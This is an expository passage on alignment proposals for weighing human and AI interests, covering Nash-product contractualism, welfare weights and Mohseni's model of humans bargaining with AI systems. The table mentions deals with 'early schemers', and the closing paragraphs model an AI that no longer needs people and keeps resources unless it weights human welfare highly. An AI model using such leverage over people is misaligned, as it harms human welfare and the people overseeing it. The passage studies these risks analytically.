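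In other proposals, an AI system acts as the arbitrator. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues) argues that AI systems should approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach under ideal conditions. The paper represents this agreement by the Nash solution, which maximizes a product with one factor for each affected agent. Because finding the exact agreement takes time and computing power, the system can use a less demanding method, such as following a rule. It scores each method by its expected Nash product minus a penalty for the time and computing power it uses, and chooses the method with the highest score.

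Subtracting a penalty for computation from the Nash product makes the unit of utility matter again. Suppose following a rule would give a product of 16, while simulating a negotiation would give 20 but add 10 to the penalty. The system follows the rule, because 16 is more than 20 − 10. If someone multiplies one agent's utility by ten, the products become 160 and 200, and the system simulates the negotiation, because 200 − 10 is more than 160. The proposal therefore needs a way to express the Nash product and the penalty in the same unit.

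Levine and colleagues also describe a simpler method that compares interests explicitly. It weights each agent's welfare and maximizes the weighted total, with equal weights as a reasonable default. Equal weights still require a common unit of welfare and a list of the agents whose welfare counts.

| Proposal | How it weighs interests | Comparison between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and property rights | each side accepts or refuses | none |
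| Deals with early schemers | a price between the two sides' limits | none |
| "No regret" payments | enough to match the AI's own alternative | none |
| Simulated agreements | Nash product minus cost | none in the product, but the cost needs a unit |
| Welfare weights | equal by default | explicit |

Agreements based on consent guarantee each side only what it would get without a deal, and for people this could be less than they had before AI. Mohseni studies this risk with a weighted Nash solution in which all humans form one party and all AI systems form the other. He attributes preferences to AI systems based on their behavior, without making any claim about what they feel.

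Suppose people need a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and can't impose costs on the AI if talks fail. If the AI doesn't care about them and would be half as productive without their help, it would give up at most half of the resources to keep that help, so a deal can leave people better off than before. If the AI would be 80% as productive without them, it would give up at most 20%, so no such deal exists. The AI's total output makes no difference, because it scales what the AI gets with and without a deal by the same factor.

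Once the AI no longer needs people, the outcome depends on how much it cares about them. Mohseni measures this by α, the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI puts on human welfare compared with its own output. If people again need a quarter of the resources and the AI can produce 10 units of output from all of them, α must be at least 0.80 in one version of the model. Measuring the same output in units ten times as large lowers the minimum to 0.28. Mohseni accepts that such numbers mean nothing without a choice of units, but argues that in any fixed units the required α approaches 1 as an AI with insatiable goals becomes more capable. The model assumes rather than shows that AI systems will come to need people less. In case they do, Mohseni recommends securing binding commitments from them while people can still halt the transition.
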